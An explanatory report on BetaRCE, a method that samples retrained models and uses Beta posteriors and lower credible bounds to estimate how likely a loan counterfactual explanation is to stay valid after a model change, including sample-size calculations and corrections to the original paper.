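# Estimating how likely a decision is to survive a change of model: Beta posteriors and credible bounds from sampled models

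## What does it mean for a decision to hold across possible models?

When a bank refuses a loan because of a machine-learning model's output, it can tell the applicant what to change to get a different decision. This advice is called a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered version of a person's input, close to the original, for which the model gives the desired decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions. In its example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

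Suppose the applicant takes eight months to raise her income by half, and in the meantime the bank retrains its model on newer records. She reapplies with the income the bank named, and the bank, using the new model, refuses her again. The bank's advice was correct for the base model, the one in use when it gave the advice, but wrong for the new one. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, proposed estimating this risk in advance by training a sample of models that could plausibly replace the base model, counting how many give the desired decision, and inferring from the count how often such models would do so in general. They named the method BetaRCE and presented it in 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference.

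### Why retraining voids good advice

The two basic properties of a counterfactual explanation are validity and proximity. Validity means that the base model assigns the altered input to the desired class, here "approve". Proximity means that the altered input is close to the original, so the person has little to change. A search for the nearest valid point tends to stop just past the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's output changes class. If the base model's cut-off for this applicant is an income of £44,900, then £45,000 is valid but only £100 above the cut-off, and a retrained model with a cut-off of £45,500 would classify her as "refuse".

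Decision boundaries move for ordinary reasons. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, mention lenders who retrain on a few more records, change the training settings, or switch to a different class of model. Retraining a neural network on the same data with a different random seed also produces a different network, because the seed determines the starting weights.

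Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) found in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that these small changes can have a large effect. For each of several datasets, they trained 100 extra networks that differed from the base model only in the seed, and another 100 that differed only in the removal of one randomly chosen training record. They then checked the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs in straight-line distance. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, changing the seed invalidated 61 percent of them on average, and removing a single record invalidated 55 percent. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, the figures were 72 and 27 percent.

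European data-protection law also lets people demand that their records be deleted. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) looked for the most damaging deletions and found that removing two records could void up to 95 percent of the advice. Typical deletion requests should do much less harm than this worst case.

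The nearest counterfactuals often fail when the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, built 200 changed versions of each base network, covering eight kinds of change, including new seeds, added and deleted records, altered training settings and different network sizes. Depending on the kind of change, the new models disagreed with the base model on only about 1 to 5 percent of test cases. But counterfactuals from the original method of Wachter and colleagues stayed valid under just 52 to 68 percent of the changed models, depending on the dataset. The gap makes sense because most test cases are some way from the boundary, while the search for proximity puts counterfactuals right beside it.

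Wachter and colleagues wrote that such advice suits models that vary little over time or that the firm has "artificially frozen" for the individual, and they suggested that a firm could promise by contract to honour the advice for a fixed period. Either arrangement would settle the matter for the applicant, but the bank would have to keep an outdated model in service or lend to people whom its current model would reject. Without such a commitment, the applicant can only estimate how likely the advice is to hold after the model changes.

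### A distribution over replacement models

The probability that a decision holds treats the replacement model as random. Stępka and colleagues ask the user to specify which changes might occur at the next retraining. They define the admissible model space as the probability distribution over the resulting models. Their experiments use three such spaces. The first varies only the random seed. The second comes from retraining on bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original training set and containing the same number of records. The third varies the network's size, from three to five layers and from 64 to 256 neurons per layer.

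Write M′ for a model drawn at random from the admissible model space and x for the counterfactual. The robustness probability is then

p = P(M′(x) = desired class).

Black and colleagues had earlier defined an "invalidation rate" over a distribution of models, which is 1 − p in this notation.

Despite the word "space", the definition uses a distribution, which specifies how often each kind of model turns up as well as which models are possible. Suppose a counterfactual remains valid under 90 percent of routine retrainings but only 40 percent of retrainings that also change the architecture. If the bank changes the architecture one time in ten, p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. If it does so half the time, p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The counterfactual and the set of possible models are the same in both cases. So a value of p means little without the distribution used to compute it,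 and the definition does not guarantee that the bank's next model will come from that distribution.

Hamman and colleagues prove that no counterfactual is safe against every similar model. They construct a model that gives the same output as the base model almost everywhere but reverses the class at or around the counterfactual, which makes the advice invalid. Ordinary retraining does not target one applicant's counterfactual, so a model like this should be rare, but the counterfactual cannot meet a requirement of p = 1 if there is any chance of drawing one.

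Certainty is possible over a narrower range of models. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) requires a counterfactual to be valid for every model whose training loss is within a fixed tolerance of the best achievable. It approximates this set of models by an ellipsoid around the base model's parameters and computes the least favourable member directly. This works for linear models and for the last layer of a neural network with the other layers held fixed. Such models cannot reverse their output at one point without also changing it nearby. The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid and ignores how likely the least favourable one is.

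There are also two practical reasons to accept a proportion below 1. First, no finite sample of models can show that p equals 1. A counterfactual with p = 0.99 has a 0.99³² ≈ 0.725 chance of getting the desired class from all of 32 sampled models, so that result barely distinguishes it from one with p = 1. Second, a stricter requirement can mean larger changes for the applicant. When Stępka and colleagues raised the level they required from 0.8 to 0.9 on HELOC with bootstrap retraining, the average distance their method had to move the initial counterfactual rose from 2.29 to 3.55, measured as the sum of changes over features scaled to run from 0 to 1.

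The user therefore sets a required level, δ, the smallest robustness probability they will accept. With p at 0.9, an applicant who does everything the bank asked still has a one in ten chance of being refused. If the bank issues a thousand pieces of advice, each with p = 0.9, a hundred will fail on average. But all thousand depend on the same replacement model, so the number that fail after any one retraining could range from almost none to several hundred.

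### Robustness is not confidence

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 for the desired class and convert it into a decision with a threshold, usually 0.5. The score is a single model's estimate of how likely the class is for that input, whereas p describes how decisions vary over a distribution of models. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that the decision has a 95 percent chance of holding. The score can be higher or lower than p, as an invented example shows.

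| Counterfactual | Base model's score | Scores of 20 retrained models | Share above 0.5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | twelve at 0.95, eight at 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.60 | nineteen at 0.60, one at 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

If these shares hold across the admissible model space, p is 0.60 at A and 0.95 at B. An applicant who trusted the base model's score would choose A, where the risk of a second refusal is eight times as high as at B.

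Points like A can arise where training data are scarce. Hamman and colleagues retrained networks on a small synthetic dataset with different starting weights and found that the boundary shifted a lot in sparse regions and very little in dense ones. The original network also gave high scores in small regions where it had overfit to particular records, and the retrained networks did not reproduce those scores. We would expect a point like B in a region with many past applicants, about 60 percent of whom repaid. Every retrained model learns roughly the same middling score there, and the score stays on the same side of the threshold. Hamman and colleagues still count a high score among the features that make a counterfactual less likely to fail, but they add that it is no guarantee on its own.

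Averaging the scores of many models does not recover p either, as the last column of the table shows. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, describe their control setting as the minimum fraction of models that should agree, but they compute the models' mean probability for the desired class. The two quantities are close when every model's score is near 0 or 1. They rank A and B differently, because the mean is slightly higher at A while the share of models that agree is much higher at B.

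The probability p also doesn't measure whether a decision is right. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of several combinations of medical-image dataset and architecture, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. Depending on the combination, the 50 networks were not unanimous on 1.2 to 50 percent of the images. All the networks also gave the same wrong classification for some images. For the loan applicant, a p near 1 means that the next model will very probably approve her, but it doesn't indicate whether she can afford the repayments.

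Such disagreement also affects people who never receive advice. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a "conflict ratio" that measures how much equally accurate models disagree about one person's case. They argue that developers of high-risk systems in the EU should make this information available to the organisations that use the systems. Unlike p, which concerns the altered application, the conflict ratio concerns the application as it stands.

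### Learning about an unknown proportion

Nobody can compute p exactly, because the admissible model space may contain infinitely many models. The user can instead draw models and check whether each one gives the desired class. Each draw is a Bernoulli trial, an experiment with two outcomes and a fixed probability of success. It is like tossing a coin that may be bent, where heads is the desired class and p is the unknown chance of heads.

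Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about such a quantity with a probability distribution, called the prior before any tosses and the posterior once the tosses are taken into account. The posterior probability of each candidate value is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed tosses under that value, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the coin's chance of heads can only be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, all equally likely beforehand, and three tosses all come up heads.

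| Chance of heads | Prior | Probability of three heads | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.216 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.750 |

The 5 percent quantile of a distribution is the smallest value at which the probability, added up from the bottom, reaches at least 0.05. In the posterior above, the running total is 0.028 at 0.3 and 0.25 at 0.6, so the 5 percent quantile is 0.6. After three heads, the chance of heads is therefore 0.6 or more with a posterior probability of at least 95 percent (here, 97.2 percent). A low quantile used this way is called a lower credible bound. A credible interval has two ends and contains the unknown value with a stated posterior probability; a 90 percent interval commonly runs from the 5 percent quantile to the 95 percent quantile. Only the lower end matters to the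 loan applicant, because she loses nothing if p turns out higher than expected.

### The Beta distribution

A real p can take any value between 0 and 1, so a smooth curve has to replace the three rows of the table. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b). Raising a shifts probability towards 1, and raising b shifts it towards 0. When a = b = 1, the curve is flat, so all values of p are equally plausible. When both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, rising towards 0 and 1. Stępka and colleagues start from a prior of this shape, with a = b = 1/2. When both are above 1, the curve has a single peak, which narrows as the parameters grow. The Beta family suits this problem because updating a Beta prior with the results of Bernoulli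 trials gives another Beta distribution.

Because of this narrowing, the method uses a low quantile instead of the mean. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their 5 percent quantiles are about 0.57 and 0.73. A user who wants 95 percent posterior probability that p is at least 0.7 would reject a counterfactual with the first posterior and accept one with the second.

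## How does a count of agreeing models become a certified level?

To check advice against a low quantile of a Beta distribution, the bank needs the distribution's two parameters. It calculates them from the prior, the number of sampled models that assign the counterfactual to the desired class, and the number that don't.

### From the count to the posterior

The user starts with a prior, Beta(a, b), draws k models from the admissible model space and applies each one to the counterfactual. For any candidate value of p, a model agrees with probability p and dissents with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply. Two agreements followed by a dissent, for example, have probability p × p × (1 − p). Any particular sequence with z agreements and k − z dissents has probability

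p^z × (1 − p)^(k−z),

whatever the order. This expression, read as a function of p with the results held fixed, is the likelihood.

As with the bent coin, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Both are a power of p times a power of 1 − p, so the exponents add:

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) × p^z (1 − p)^(k−z) = p^(a+z−1) (1 − p)^(b+k−z−1).

Apart from the constant that makes the total probability 1, this is the density of Beta(a + z, b + k − z). Each agreeing model adds 1 to the first parameter, and each dissenting model adds 1 to the second. A user who knows only the total z, not the order, gets the same posterior, because the likelihood's extra factor for the number of possible orders doesn't contain p and cancels in the rescaling.

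The prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family. The update therefore needs no numerical integration and can be done one model at a time, with the posterior after ten models serving as the prior for the eleventh. Conjugacy also lets us read a and b as counts of agreeing and dissenting models observed before the first draw. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 1/2, counts as half an agreeing model and half a dissenting one. That is little compared with 32 real models, but when nearly all the models agree, the prior's shape matters more than its small weight suggests.

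### The checking algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper by Stępka and colleagues carries out this update for a single counterfactual. The user supplies the counterfactual, its desired class, the admissible model space, and the values of δ, α and k. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set a = b = 0.5, the Jeffreys prior.
2. Draw a model from the admissible model space.
3. Apply the model to the counterfactual. If the output is the desired class, add 1 to a. Otherwise, add 1 to b.
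4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of draws reaches k.
5. Compute the (1 − α) quantile of Beta(a, b), which is the lower credible bound. Accept the counterfactual if the bound is at least δ.

The base model plays no part in these steps. BetaRCE checks separately that the base model also gives the desired class.

As written, the algorithm trains k new models for every counterfactual. Stępka and colleagues avoid this by training the sampled ensemble once, storing it and reusing it for all applicants. The remaining computation is fast for small networks. When Kostrzewa and Zięba ran BetaRCE on a laptop with 32 stored networks, a request for one counterfactual took a median of 0.016 seconds, excluding training, even though the search may check many candidates before one passes. Kostrzewa and colleagues still list these repeated checks as a drawback of the method, and the checks would take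 longer with larger models.

The paper calls the algorithm "bootstrap verification", which is misleading. In statistics, bootstrapping means resampling the observed data with replacement to see how much an estimate varies. One of the paper's three admissible spaces does consist of models trained on bootstrap samples of the training records, but the checking step draws models, counts the results and updates a prior, without resampling anything. If all 32 models agree, every resample of those 32 results also contains 32 agreements, so a true bootstrap would put the lower bound for p at exactly 1. The Bayesian update gives a bound below 1 because 32 agreements are also quite likely when p is a little below 1.

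The paper's definition of a (δ, α)-robust counterfactual concerns a probability, whereas step 5 checks a quantile. Theorem 1 connects the two. Write F(δ) for the posterior probability that p is at most δ. In this report's notation, the definition requires P(p > δ) > α, and the following statements are equivalent:

- P(p > δ) > α
- 1 − F(δ) > α
- F(δ) < 1 − α
- δ < F⁻¹(1 − α), the (1 − α) quantile.

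The last step works because F is continuous and strictly increasing from 0 to 1, as it is for every Beta distribution. The theorem covers only one direction, that a counterfactual which passes the check meets the definition. The proof in the appendix goes the other way, from the definition to the quantile, but each step is reversible, so both directions hold. The one mismatch is that the algorithm accepts a bound equal to δ, while the definition requires strictly more. An exact tie is too unlikely to matter in practice.

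Stępka and colleagues compare their definition to "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of when a learning algorithm can be trusted to find a nearly accurate rule. δ corresponds to "approximately", because it allows for some failing models, and α corresponds to "probably". The resemblance is only formal, because probability in the learning theory refers to the random sample, with the truth held fixed, whereas in the certificate it describes what the user still doesn't know about p once the sample is fixed. A credibility of 95 percent therefore doesn't mean that 5 percent of certificates are false, and the rate of false certification must be calculated separately.

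### An example with 32 models

In their comparison with other methods, Stępka and colleagues use 32 sampled models, the Jeffreys prior and α = 0.95. If all 32 models agree, then z = 32 and the posterior is Beta(0.5 + 32, 0.5 + 0) = Beta(32.5, 0.5). The lower credible bound is the 5 percent quantile of this posterior. It has no simple formula, but any statistics package can compute it. In R, qbeta(0.05, 32.5, 0.5) returns about 0.942.

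Each dissenting model moves 1 from the first parameter to the second:

| Dissenting models | Share that agree | Posterior | Lower credible bound | Posterior probability that p > 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | Beta(32.5, 0.5) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.969 | Beta(31.5, 1.5) | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.938 | Beta(30.5, 2.5) | 0.838 | 0.746 |
| 3 | 0.906 | Beta(29.5, 3.5) | 0.795 | 0.514 |

A required level of 0.9 therefore needs all 32 models to agree. With one dissenting model, the probability that p exceeds 0.9 is 0.918, below the 0.95 the user asked for. A required level of 0.8 allows two dissenting models. The check is stricter than comparing the raw share with the required level, since a counterfactual that holds under 29 of the 32 models, or 90.6 percent, narrowly misses a certificate even for 0.8.

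The bound can take only 33 values, one for each possible count, and these are far apart near the top. Any required level between 0.885 and 0.942 can be met only if all 32 models agree, so a bank that raised its requirement from 0.89 to 0.94 would accept exactly the same counterfactuals as before. To certify 0.95, it would have to sample more models.

Kostrzewa and Zięba also set k = 32, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95 when they tested BetaRCE against other methods. The table implies that all 32 sampled models agreed on every counterfactual that BetaRCE certified in those tests.

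### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The paper gives α as 0.9 in some places and 0.95 in others, but both values describe the same lower bound. The value 0.9 refers to a two-sided interval. *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability* (2018), a paper on estimating the probability that a system reaches a given state, uses the standard "equal-tailed" interval, which leaves the same posterior probability outside each end. The lower end of a 90 percent equal-tailed interval is the 5 percent quantile, which is also the one-sided bound for α = 0.95.

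Stępka and colleagues used both ends of the credible interval in their first experiment, where they gave the credibility as 0.9. Their later comparison used only the lower end, so they restated the credibility as 0.95. When all 32 models agree, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.942 to 0.9999, and the certified level is 0.942.

Confusing the two conventions can reverse a decision. Suppose a bank reads that α = 0.9 and enters that in Algorithm 1, which then computes the 10 percent quantile. If 31 of 32 models agree, this quantile is 0.906, and the counterfactual passes at δ = 0.9. With α = 0.95, the bound is 0.884, and the same counterfactual fails.

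An appendix table in the paper understates the highest level that k unanimous models can certify at various values of α. The accompanying text gives both prior parameters as 0.5, but the entries don't follow from that prior (the Jeffreys prior) and a tail of 1 − α. For one model and α = 0.95, these would give about 0.23, while the table gives 0.158. The printed figure matches a uniform prior with a 2.5 percent tail. One agreement turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(2, 1), for which the probability of a value at or below p is p², and √0.025 = 0.158. The same rule gives 0.025^(1/33) = 0.894 for 32 models. A user who relied on the table would conclude that 32 unanimous models can't certify 0.9 at α = 0.95, although Algorithm 1 gives a bound of 0.942.

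*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends two intervals for small samples, the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval and the non-Bayesian Wilson interval. That advice concerns two-sided intervals, in which a lower end that errs too often can be offset by an upper end that errs too rarely. A certificate uses only one end, so the advice may not carry over. According to *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which cites work by Liu and Kott, the Wilson interval's one-sided lower bound exceeds the true proportion too often when that proportion is low and too rarely when it is high. The Jeffreys interval avoids this bias, so it is the better of the two for a certificate.

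### The chance that the next model agrees

The certificate is a statement about p, the proportion of all admissible models that agree. The loan applicant will face only one of them, and she may simply want to know the chance that it approves her. If p were known, the answer would be p. Since it isn't, the answer is the average of p over the posterior, which is the mean of the Beta distribution:

P(next model agrees) = (a + z) / (a + b + k).

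Statisticians call this the posterior predictive probability. With the Jeffreys prior and 32 of 32 models agreeing, it is 32.5/33, or about 0.985. Each dissenting model lowers it by 1/33, or about 3 percentage points, so it is about 0.955 with one dissenter, 0.924 with two and 0.894 with three.

The figure 0.985 is the mean of the posterior, and 0.942 is a deliberately pessimistic value from the lower tail of the same posterior. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) gives both formulas for a similar unanimous case, in which all n sampled values fall inside one region of a chart. The mean is (n + 1/2)/(n + 1), and the lower bound is a quantile of Beta(n + 1/2, 1/2).

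When all 32 sampled models agree, the raw share of agreeing models would put the decision's chance of survival at 1, which is too confident for 32 draws. The prior adds half a dissenting model to the count, which keeps the estimate below 1. Kostrzewa and colleagues treat their ensemble's mean score as a predictive probability of this kind, but they give no lower bound for it and leave a formal guarantee like BetaRCE's to future work.

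For a person deciding whether to act on one piece of advice, the predictive probability is the more useful number. She will be approved or refused once, so two posteriors with the same mean give her the same chance of approval, even if one is much wider. Suppose 31 of 32 models approve her at an income of £45,000, and all 32 approve her at £47,000. Only the second counterfactual can be certified for 0.9, but a pass or fail result doesn't show her that the chance of approval is already 95.5 percent at £45,000 and that the extra £2,000 raises it to 98.5 percent. If we leave aside how the bank found the two incomes, the larger raise is worth pursuing only if the burden of the additional effort is less than about 3 percent of what the loan is worth to her.

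She also learns less from the certificate than from the count. Suppose the bank reports only that p exceeds 0.9 with a posterior probability of at least 0.95. In the worst case, p is barely above 0.9 with probability 0.95 and is 0 otherwise, so she can infer only that her chance is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the bank tells her that 32 of 32 models agreed and which prior it used, she can calculate the 0.985.

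The bank has better reasons to care about the lower bound. If it gives the same advice year after year, through many retrainings, the long-run failure rate will be 1 − p, and an overestimate of p will keep costing its customers money. The bank can also train more models before it issues any advice, so it needs to know how far the estimate might move, which the predictive probability doesn't show. After a single agreeing model, the Jeffreys prior gives a predictive probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, but the lower credible bound is only about 0.23.

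### Assumptions behind the calculation

Both the certificate and the predictive probability assume that the k models are independent draws from the stated distribution and that the choice of counterfactual does not depend on their results.

The derivation assumed independence when it multiplied the probabilities of the separate results. Suppose a programming error fills the ensemble with 32 copies of one network. If that network approves the applicant, Algorithm 1 returns a bound of 0.942, but the evidence is a single draw, which supports a bound of only 0.23.

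Partial dependence is easier to overlook. To save effort, a bank might draw eight bootstrap samples and train four networks with different seeds on each. Networks trained on the same records will tend to agree or dissent together. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, a standard formula from survey sampling divides the sample size by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The 32 networks carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, but the algorithm still adds a total of 32 to the Beta parameters.

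Even independent draws can come from a narrower distribution than the user has in mind. In the test by Kostrzewa and Zięba, the 32 models were trained on different bootstrap samples but all began from the base model's starting weights. The resulting p therefore describes retraining on resampled data from the same starting weights. A bank that also expects to change the seed should draw a new one for each model. It should also leave the base model out of the ensemble, because the search has already ensured that the base model agrees, so including it would add a guaranteed success to the count.

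The second assumption makes each result a fair trial. If the bank settles on an income of £45,000 and then consults 32 new models, each approves with probability p, and the count is informative about p. If it instead raises the income step by step until all 32 approve, the count at the chosen income will be 32 whatever the value of p, because the bank stops only when all 32 approve. BetaRCE searches in much the same way, applying Algorithm 1 to many candidates near the initial counterfactual and returning the closest one that passes. Stępka and colleagues remark that any counterfactual found this way is (δ, α)-robust because it has passed the check, but the posterior in that check is calculated as if the 32 models had not been used to choose the counterfactual.

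## How many models have to be sampled?

The number of sampled models limits the level that Algorithm 1 can certify for a counterfactual, however good the counterfactual is. A bank that wants to certify a given level therefore has to train enough models that a unanimous result would reach that level.

### The highest level that k models can certify

Theorem 2 in the paper by Stępka and colleagues gives this ceiling. If all k models agree, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b), so the highest level that k models can certify is

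δ_max = the (1 − α) quantile of Beta(a + k, b).

Changing one model from dissenting to agreeing multiplies the posterior density by a constant times p/(1 − p). This factor increases with p, so probability moves from low values of p to high ones and every quantile rises.

Repeating the change until no models dissent gives the highest bound. One more agreeing model multiplies the density by a constant times p, which also rises with p, so the highest bound increases with k. The argument works for any Beta prior and any α, but the theorem as stated assumes that α exceeds 0.5 and that a and b are equal whole numbers, which would exclude the Jeffreys prior in the paper's algorithm. The appendix relaxes the second condition to equal positive numbers.

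The proof that Stępka and colleagues posted in February 2025 contains an error in Lemma 3. When n is larger than m, the posterior after n agreements and m dissents has less probability below any given point than the posterior after m agreements and n dissents, but the lemma states that it has more. For example, with a uniform prior, n = 2 and m = 1, the posteriors are Beta(3, 2) and Beta(2, 3), and their probabilities below 0.5 are 0.3125 and 0.6875. The error comes from comparing the two densities only above 0.5, although the probabilities accumulate from 0.

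Reversing the inequality would make the lemma true but would not complete the proof. The reversed lemma would rank 31 agreements and one dissent above one agreement and 31 dissents, but the proof requires showing that 32 agreements rank above 31. The argument from p/(1 − p) shows this, so the theorem is still true.

### The smallest sufficient sample

With the Jeffreys prior and α = 0.95, the ceiling equals

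(2k + 1) / (2k + 1 + t²),

where t is the 97.5 percent quantile of Student's t distribution with 2k + 1 degrees of freedom, which statistics textbooks tabulate. For 17 models, t is 2.030 and the ceiling is 35/(35 + 4.121) = 0.895. For 18 models, t is 2.026 and the ceiling is 37/(37 + 4.105) = 0.9001. So a required level of 0.9 needs at least 18 models.

In large samples, t² is close to 3.84, so the smallest k is roughly 1.9/(1 − δ). Halving 1 − δ, the share of models that the user will tolerate giving a different decision, therefore roughly doubles the required sample.

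| Required level δ | Smallest k from Theorem 2 | Smallest k from the rule behind the paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 71 |
| 0.99 | 191 | 367 |

The last column follows the faulty appendix table described earlier, whose entries equal ((1 − α)/2)^(1/(k+1)).

Because of its error, someone who plans with the table will train about twice as many models as necessary. This doesn't weaken any certificate, because Algorithm 1 still computes the correct bound from those models. At a level of 0.9, ten of the 17 extra models come from using a uniform prior instead of the Jeffreys prior, and the other seven come from halving the tail.

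Stępka and colleagues write that they used the formula in Theorem 2 to choose 32 models for δ = 0.9. But the formula gives only 18 under their prior, and the rule behind their table gives 35.

### How often good advice fails the check

The smallest k makes a certificate possible, but a good counterfactual may still fail to get one. If all k sampled models must agree, a counterfactual with true robustness p passes with probability p^k. With 32 models, a counterfactual with p = 0.95 passes only 19 percent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), even though its robustness is above the required 0.9. The pass rate rises to 52 percent for p = 0.98 and 72 percent for p = 0.99.

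Adding models makes this worse until the sample is large enough for the check to allow a dissenting model. For δ = 0.9, all the models must agree when 18 to 37 are sampled. The check allows one dissenting model when 38 to 53 are sampled, and a second from 54.

| Sampled models | Dissenting models allowed | Passes if p = 0.95 | Passes if p = 0.98 | Passes if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 40% | 70% | 83% |
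| 32 | 0 | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| 37 | 0 | 15% | 47% | 69% |
| 38 | 1 | 43% | 82% | 94% |
| 54 | 2 | 49% | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 5 | 62% | 98% | over 99% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution. For 38 models, for example, the chance of passing is p³⁸ + 38 × (1 − p) × p³⁷.

The 38th model raises the chance of passing at p = 0.98 from 47 to 82 percent. This makes 32 an awkward choice for a required level of 0.9, because it needs 14 more models than the minimum and rejects more good counterfactuals. It also rejects more bad ones, and a unanimous result certifies 0.942 instead of 0.900. But a bank that can train 32 models can probably train six more, and should if it wants to reject fewer good counterfactuals.

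When BetaRCE rejects a candidate, it keeps searching further from the initial counterfactual until one passes, so the applicant still gets advice, but has to make a larger change. If £45,000 has a robustness probability of 0.95 but one of the 32 sampled models gives a different decision from the rest at that figure, the bank may tell her to reach £47,000.

The bank reuses the same ensemble, so other applicants are affected too. If all the models must agree, a single outlier network can raise the requirement for every applicant whose counterfactual falls where that network's output differs from the rest. Allowing one model to differ prevents any single network from blocking a certificate on its own.

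### Whether more models make the advice more robust

Stępka and colleagues varied k, the number of sampled models, on the HELOC credit data and found that larger samples gave narrower 90 percent credible intervals. They attribute this to the greater variety of Beta distributions a larger sample can produce. A more direct explanation is that a Beta posterior with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + k + 1), which shrinks as k grows if m stays fixed.

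Average empirical robustness, measured on fresh models, did not clearly depend on k, so Stępka and colleagues recommend the lowest k that can certify the required level.

There was little reason to expect empirical robustness to rise with the number of sampled models. Sampling more models doesn't change p at any point, but it changes which points pass. For δ = 0.9, a counterfactual needs agreement from every model in a sample of 18, 97.4 percent of a sample of 38, or 95 percent of a sample of 100, and the required share keeps falling towards 90 percent as the sample grows. BetaRCE returns the closest candidate that passes, so a larger sample can let it return one nearer to the initial counterfactual, where p is lower but still sufficient.

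We therefore expect sampling more models to help mainly by making the changes asked of the applicant smaller. The experiment plotted interval width and empirical robustness against k, but not distance. Its results support using the lowest sufficient k when a bank is short of computing time, but they don't show that the applicant would do equally well with that k.

Kostrzewa and colleagues chose 40 models for their own method because adding more barely changed the ensemble's mean score. This is a reasonable criterion for an average, which can settle early, but a lower credible bound takes longer to settle. If all the models agree, the bound rises from 0.953 with 40 models to 0.995 with 400, although the share that agree is 1 in both cases.

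### Computing cost

The computing time for training grows in proportion to k. If one model takes eight hours to train, 18 models take six days and 191 take 64 days, although the bank can train them in parallel. The bank can then reuse the ensemble for every applicant until it replaces the base model. It then needs a new ensemble, because the admissible model space is defined in terms of retrainings of the current base model.

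The search adds computation for each applicant. BetaRCE uses a general search method called Growing Spheres, which draws n random candidates from a region around the initial counterfactual, checks them all, and then shrinks or expands the region. Stępka and colleagues count n·k + 1 model calls for each step, with k calls to check each candidate's robustness and one call to the base model to check validity. But each of the n candidates needs its own validity check, so the correct count seems to be n(k + 1). At k = 32 the difference is about 3 percent. The number of steps depends on the search settings, and Growing Spheres has no theoretical limit on how long it takes to find a good solution.

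The bank can skip many of these calls without changing any decision. Once a candidate has more dissenting models than the check allows, the remaining models can't rescue it. Under a unanimity rule, the search can drop a candidate at the first dissent, after an average of

(1 − p^k) / (1 − p)

calls. With 32 models, that is about two calls for a candidate with p = 0.5 and about ten for one with p = 0.9.

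Kostrzewa and colleagues use the ensemble's scores once, to train a generative model of where realistic inputs lie at each level of agreement. They then search with that model alone. On HELOC, with 500 applicants, their method took about as long as BetaRCE.

Stępka and colleagues suggest another way to save queries, which is to train an auxiliary model that predicts the Beta parameters for any candidate. But those parameters would be predictions instead of counts, so the derivation of the posterior would no longer apply.

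### Stopping when the evidence is decisive

A few models are enough to identify a very poor counterfactual, but a borderline one may need hundreds. A fixed k uses the same number of models for both. Sequential sampling instead adjusts the number based on the results so far.

Jha, Clarke and colleagues (2009), in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*, developed such a procedure for statistical model checking, which uses repeated simulations to decide whether a random system has some property with at least a required probability. Each simulation corresponds to one sampled model here. Their algorithm runs a simulation, updates a Beta posterior and computes

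B = 1/F(δ) − 1,

where F(δ) is again the posterior probability that p is at most δ. It accepts the required level when B exceeds a threshold T, rejects it when B falls below 1/T, and otherwise runs another simulation. Jha and colleagues prove that it stops eventually with probability 1.

They call B a Bayes factor, but the formula gives the posterior odds that p exceeds δ. A threshold of 19 therefore matches α = 0.95, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. A Bayes factor measures how far the data have shifted the odds, so it is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2010) includes this division.

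The correction matters to anyone who uses the method to issue certificates. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that p exceeds 0.9 is 0.205, which gives prior odds of 0.258. A Bayes factor of 19 then gives posterior odds of 19 × 0.258 = 4.9, or a posterior probability of only 0.83. Nine agreeing models would pass that threshold, whereas a certificate requires 18.

The gap widens at higher levels. In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, the algorithm accepted a level of 0.99 after 69 simulations. With a uniform prior, the corrected formula and a threshold of 100, it would stop at that count if every simulation succeeded. But the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.99 would then be only 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ = 0.505. A bank should therefore base its stopping rule on the posterior odds.

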